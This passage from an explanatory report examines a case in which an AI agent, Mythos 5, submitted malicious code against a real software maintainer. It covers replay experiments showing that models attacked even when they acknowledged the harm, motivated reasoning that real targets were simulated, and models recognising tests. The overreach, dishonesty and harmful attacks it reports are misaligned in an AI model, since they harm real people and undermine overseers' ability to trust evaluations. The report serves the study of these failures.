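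Mythos 5 had referred to its targets as "personas", so it may have taken them for fictional characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this explained the attack. During a long task, software periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with simulated responses from the outside world, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

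The additions showed why the attack was wrong, and with about four of them Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Yet even with all 16, it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs, so it was not simply ignoring the summary.

This counts heavily against the idea that Mythos 5 attacked only because it lacked evidence that its target was real. It does not settle what the model assumed while working, which may differ from its answer to a direct question. The model often gave bad reasons for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent. Human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file, so the likelihood ratio is about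 1 and the file should not have changed the odds. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect "motivated reasoning", in which a model wrongly concludes that its way of completing a task is acceptable.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, because the researchers found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in just three models when they asked only whether the maintainer was real. The replays were also simulations. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

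The seventh model, Opus 5.5, never attacked in the replays. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in an alignment test. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own investigation also found severe overreach and dishonesty in Mythos 5. But according to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. Improvements from training should carry over to real work, but good behaviour that depends on recognising a test may not. Comparing runs with and without signs of awareness would help to separate the explanations, though awareness that leaves no sign could still mislead the researchers.

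### Does behaviour in an unrealistic test count?

One argument for unrealistic tests is that they reveal dispositions, or tendencies to act in a certain way under certain conditions. Engineers put far more weight on a beam than it normally carries to learn how it fails. Similarly, if an agent attacks someone in a contrived scenario, the test has revealed a tendency that training did not remove.

A critic can reply that a disposition includes the conditions under which it appears. A person who shoots people in a video game shows a tendency to shoot game characters, and nobody would conclude that they are likely to shoot a neighbour. On this view, when an agent recognises a test, its behaviour shows only how it acts in tests.

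The game player, however, can reliably tell a character from a neighbour. Mythos 5 called real people simulated, and stronger evidence that its target was real did not stop it. Testers can also give an agent false information. Anthropic described separate incidents in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected it to the real internet. Some models also say during deployment that they are in a simulation. A tendency to attack people the agent believes are fictional is therefore dangerous in itself. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of a fault even when the model says it recognises the simulation, and the July incident supports their recommendation.

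The critic's objection is stronger for good behaviour, because an agent behaving well after recognising a test is weak evidence of what it would do without that recognition. After revising its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The critic is also right about frequencies, since Hsu and Arnesen found that models could look worse in tests than in production.

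A test can give a useful rate even if the agent sometimes suspects it is being tested. Ivanov, who designed a set of test scenarios called LURE, argues that it would be acceptable for models to suspect tests in deployment too, as long as they could not tell tests from deployment. The formula for the test rate supports this, because if the agent suspects a test equally often in both settings, and the situations otherwise match, the two rates will be equal. Ivanov reports making the LURE scenarios indistinguishable from production data. In the replayed ChatGPT conversations, models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as they did in production. But an agent that often mistakes real work for a test may treat real people as part of an exercise, so developers still have a reason to reduce that suspicion in deployment.
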